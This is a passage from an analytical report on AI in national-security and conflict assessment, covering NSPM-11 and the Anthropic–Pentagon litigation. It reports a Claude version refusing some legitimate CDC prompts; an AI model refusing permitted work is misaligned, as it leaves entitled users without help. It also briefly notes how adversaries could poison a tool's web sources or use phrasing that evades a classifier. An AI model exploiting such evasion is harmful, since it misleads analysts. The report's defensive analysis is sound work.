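At Belsar, the check on the data might cover whether a field report identifies the villager who supplied it. The check on infrastructure and computing might cover whether a company or government with an interest in the conflict could read the file. The check on the model could cover whether it tends to miss attacks by soldiers, as Mistral did in Nigeria. The last check, on the application, would cover the consequences of an error, such as whether a false "third attack" could lead aid workers to leave people who need them.

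Separating the layers is useful because a system can be safe at one layer and harmful at another. A well-tested model could still expose an informant if staff ran it on an insecure server. But UNSSC's account names no official who must approve each layer or could stop a project, so the approach is more like a design method than a system of accountability. Speakers in the same UNSSC series recognised this weakness in AI ethics generally. They called for turning principles into specific compliance practices, and for open documentation that would let outsiders see what an organisation had done.

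A UNSSC panel said in 2026 that human oversight preserves accountability only if decisions remain explainable and politically grounded. By that standard, a DPPA officer who signed a briefing would need to be able to defend it without referring to the model.

### UN resolutions and the military AI summits

The General Assembly has dealt with civilian and military AI in separate texts, and conflict assessment does not fit neatly into either category. Its first broad resolution on AI, in March 2024, called for safe and trustworthy systems but applied only to the "non-military domain". The scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the Assembly set up in August 2025 are also limited to that domain. A foreign ministry's early-warning tool would count as civilian, but neither the panel nor the dialogue is tasked with inspecting particular systems.

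In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies to such systems from design to retirement. It covers more than weapons, so it can apply to an army's intelligence analysis, but it sets no standards for sources, accuracy or review. A further resolution in December 2025 arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution is legally binding.

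The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced wording that is more relevant to analysis. The first was held in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries supported a *Blueprint for Action*, which mentions weapons and also decision-support systems used in combat. It calls for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include an assessment that an enemy was about to launch, even if the software that helped write it had no connection to a weapon.

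Support was weaker at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not. The REAIM texts apply to armed forces, so they would cover the Belsar assessment if a military intelligence staff had written it. If a civilian intelligence agency had written the same half-page for the same minister, its government could argue that neither the military texts nor the civilian ones applied.

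## Disputes over responsible deployment

### Speed or assurance

An agency that spends a year testing a language model has to use older tools in the meantime, but if it skips the test, it finds the model's errors in live assessments. The White House thinks American agencies have mostly been too slow. In NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, it blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It argues that rivals have kept deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes with little regard for human oversight. It also wants to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

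Some staff notice that gap. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes with a paid chatbot at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it covers time but not quality. Forecasting bots drew level with professionals within about a year, which is better evidence that delay has disadvantages.

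The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects to what the memorandum removed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that President Biden's framework prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for risky ones, while NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on protecting anyone's rights. EPIC also objects to wording that refers only to "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too. EPIC is mainly concerned with rights, but the rules it wants back included the warning on reports written by AI alone, so its criticism also matters for the accuracy of assessments.

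Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the same memorandum as a turn towards caution. Both readings are right about the text, but they start from different baselines. Klare compares NSPM-11 with Trump's own 2025 orders, which set out to dismantle regulation, so the demand for rigorous testing is new by comparison. EPIC compares it with Biden's framework, which was much more specific.

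The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains two assessments, by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a way to manage the government's dependence on technology it did not build and cannot replicate. He thinks it treats both speed and safeguards as requirements. But he says a standard's value depends on how well compliance can be verified, and he wants Congress to put the main rules into law and fund independent evaluation.

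Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He doubts whether the White House will follow its own policy, because he believes it has acted as though executive power had no limits. Publishing the promised test methods would partly answer Nguyen, but only the government's actions could resolve Horowitz's doubt, for instance if an agency withdrew a popular tool because it had failed a test.

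Participants in this debate disagree about whether testing has to come before deployment, though hardly any of them argue against testing itself. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Maven project, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that he is all for speed, but that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11 assumes speed and safety can proceed in parallel.

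That assumption is reasonable for translation, where people find mistakes quickly. It is much weaker for forecasts of escalation, which take years to test. A silent trial, however, would let an agency adopt a model quickly without exposing ministers to untested warnings.

### May a supplier limit what a government does with its model?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's new chatbot platform, officials demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic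 dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and on 26 February Amodei refused.

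The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

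Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, two judges to one |
| Risk covered by the law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | The company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
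| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation under the second law stands |

The courts disagreed more about the Pentagon's motive than about the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as saying they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

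On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and by early December there appeared to be no decision on the petition and no settlement.

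The government's best argument is about accountability for war, since voters can remove a president but not the directors of a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of an essential system makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. The majority in Washington shared that worry and raised the possibility that constrained models would shut down during a military operation.

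Anthropic's case rests partly on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from this understanding, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The fear of a sudden shutdown also has little support in the San Francisco record, where Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users ask the model.

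The appeal judges replied more convincingly that the Pentagon has to keep replacing its models and that Anthropic shapes each new version in training. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every supplier trains its new versions, and in the San Francisco case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left distrust of Anthropic in particular, which is hard to reconcile with the government's simultaneous efforts to adopt Mythos, the company's most powerful model at the time. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes those efforts.

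The two disputed limits would not have affected the half-page on Belsar, because the contract allowed foreign-intelligence analysis. But behavior that a model learns in training can affect such work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A model could similarly refuse to discuss a massacre even if the agency's contract allowed "all lawful uses".

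Changing suppliers matters more for analysts. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 per cent complete. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute. According to Vincent, he said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Neither popularity nor speed shows how accurate a model is, and an agency that had measured how often Claude invented details in its drafts would have to measure again for each replacement.

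### The contract-termination clause

NSPM-11 makes it easier for the government to win a repeat of the dispute. It directs the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

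The clause's policy is that no company may have the "capability to prevent use of" a system that Americans depend on for their missions, or to disable, degrade or secretly change it. The clause does not expressly prohibit limits on use. Anthropic's limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing, so a lawyer could argue that they gave it no such capability. The government would presumably reply that a right to sue also counts as a capability.

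Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, told Breaking Defense that she is waiting to see how officials turn the policy into contract clauses. Shanahan suggested that if the administration loses in court, it could use the memorandum to try again to cancel Anthropic's contracts. Tillipman thought this was unlikely to succeed.

The same policies require AI to be reliable, so an agency could in principle use the clause against a supplier whose drafting tool kept inventing attacks. That would be a good use of it, but a supplier that found its model poor at telling a bluff from a real mobilisation might also hesitate to exclude that use in writing. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade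 association CCIA, makes a related complaint about uncertainty for contractors.

Contracts could reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to disclose known weaknesses while leaving decisions about use to the government. They would not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use, which Nguyen calls the deeper question. A company can decline to sell, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. Neither point justifies punishing a company for openly stating its terms.

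### Human sign-off

Horowitz writes that military AI should be governed by keeping people responsible and accountable, and that experts from both American parties have argued this for years. If someone signs an assessment, the minister has a person to question, and the signer may also be more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-reliance on an automated aid.

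Critics reply that the person who signed often could not have caught the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate.

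These findings are compatible. Accountability can make people look harder at evidence available to them, such as the reports behind the "third attack" at Belsar, but it can't give them more time or access to evidence they never had, such as how a contractor's forecasting model works.

Lack of time is the more common obstacle. If a draft contains twenty statements and each takes five minutes to trace to its source, checking the draft takes 100 minutes. An analyst who signs six drafts a day would need ten hours for checking alone. If the analyst's manager allows four hours, at least 60 per cent of the statements go unchecked, and readers cannot tell this from the signature.

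Managers can also require staff to use the tool. One Pentagon official told Vincent about refusing to see staff members who had not run their work through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. American intelligence rules allow analysts to reject a model's output, but it would be harsh to place all the blame for an error the tool introduced on an analyst who was ordered to use it.

The football case in Birmingham supports both sides. Senior officers approved the police report, but their approval did not protect the people who relied on it. However, because those officers had defined duties, the police watchdog could investigate the chief constable, who is answerable for how his force checked its work whether or not he saw the Copilot search.

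An agency could assign responsibility for each part of an assessment in advance. The desk officer would sign for the sources, the head of the data team for the forecast and its test record, and the manager for the time allowed for review. With several people signing, each might blame another for an error. One official should therefore answer to the minister for the whole assessment, while any penalty should fall on whoever could have prevented the error.

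### Should some judgements be closed to language models?

The Biden administration's 2024 framework prohibited agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could still use AI in nuclear warning, even to draft the warning, as long as people remained part of the process. NSPM-11 replaced the framework but included no public list of prohibited uses.

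A complete ban would be stricter. One argument for it is that attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks every day for an incoming nuclear attack, never misses one, and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Nobody can test whether the system never misses an attack, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. An LLM would make matters worse by attaching a fluent explanation to each false alarm, which people would have only minutes to check.

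Warning systems without AI also produce false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The case is better evidence for having a second, independent source of information than for the conclusion people often draw from it, that machines should be kept out of such decisions. In 1979 a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a Soviet attack, and software that compared the alert with the exercise schedule might have helped.

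The effect of banning LLMs from nuclear warning would depend on which part of the work the ban covered. Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight, and LLMs add little to their measurements, so a ban on using them for that judgement would make little difference. Warning that a crisis may turn nuclear over several weeks involves ordinary analysis of speeches, troop movements and intercepted messages. A ban there would rule out LLM translation and search, even when an analyst had days to check the results.

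An accusation that an army massacred villagers can lead to sanctions or retaliation that a later correction may not undo. Some models also miss more attacks by soldiers than by rebels, as Mistral did in Nigeria. If an investigator relied on such a model to decide which side was responsible, its errors would favour the soldiers.

Others argue that refusing to use a better tool also leads to deaths. The White House makes the military case in NSPM-11, arguing that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. The argument applies to early warning too. Suppose 10,000 reports from a region include 100 that describe attacks on civilians, and an aid agency's staff have time to read 2,000. If they chose reports at random, they would find about 20 of the 100. A classifier with 75 per cent recall and 15 per cent precision would flag 500 reports, and by reading those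 first the staff would find 75. Banning the classifier would therefore leave at least 50 more reports of attacks unread, when some of the victims' neighbours might still be in danger.

This example shows that a search tool can be valuable even when 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong, if people read what it flags. It does not justify using the model to determine who carried out the attacks. Finding more reports can save lives only if somebody acts on them, and no published study appears to have measured lives saved or lost through LLM-supported assessments.

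The argument that LLMs could save lives also depends on their performing better than existing methods. An agency can show that a classifier finds more reports than its staff do, so banning its use for searches would need a strong justification. There is no way to show that an LLM recognises a nuclear attack more reliably than existing systems. Agencies should therefore keep LLMs out of judgements when a mistake would be irreversible and no realistic test is possible, or when nobody would have time to check the answer. Detecting a nuclear launch meets all these conditions. When assigning blame for a massacre, there is usually time to check, so it would be enough to require that people establish responsibility from the original evidence.

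Someone would still have to impose such rules. A supplier that refused nuclear warning work might now lose its contract, and a president can withdraw a predecessor's prohibitions. Nguyen proposes that Congress set the limits in law, which would be more durable, though his proposal mainly concerns domestic surveillance.

### Can secret oversight be enough?

Intelligence agencies have good reasons not to publish everything about their models. If the Northern Front knew which websites a ministry's search tool reads, it could plant stories on them. If an army knew which phrases lead a classifier to miss attacks on civilians, it could use them in its press statements. Secret oversight can also be more thorough than public debate, because an inspector with a security clearance can read the file, the prompt and the source's name, while a journalist may see none of them.

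The history of surveillance gives reasons to doubt that closed oversight is enough. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of records of Americans' phone calls, usually after hearing only from the government. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An official oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. Judges and legislators had supervised it for years without acting on the weaknesses that open debate exposed.

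In the recent dispute over Anthropic's AI, openness corrected a technical error that officials had accepted in private. The company saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. They included a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Once the company could respond with evidence about how deployed models work, the government backed away from its claim of backdoor access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court of appeals still upheld the other designation, so openness did not decide the outcome.

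A conflict assessment rarely has an opponent who can challenge it this way. The Northern Front will not sue over a false "third attack", and the villagers around Belsar will never see the half-page. Overseers could partly compensate by giving a security-cleared specialist the job of arguing against the tool, with access to its logs and the power to commission tests. That specialist would be much better placed to challenge the tool than an inspector who receives only the agency's own account.

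Agencies could also keep prompts, sources and specific weaknesses secret, because these details would help an enemy, and publish each year how many assessments a model had drafted, how many had needed correction and how often officials had waived a rule. The published totals would let outsiders see whether errors were becoming more or less common. An agency might object that an enemy could learn something even from an error rate, but a yearly figure covering thousands of statements would reveal very little about how to deceive a particular tool.
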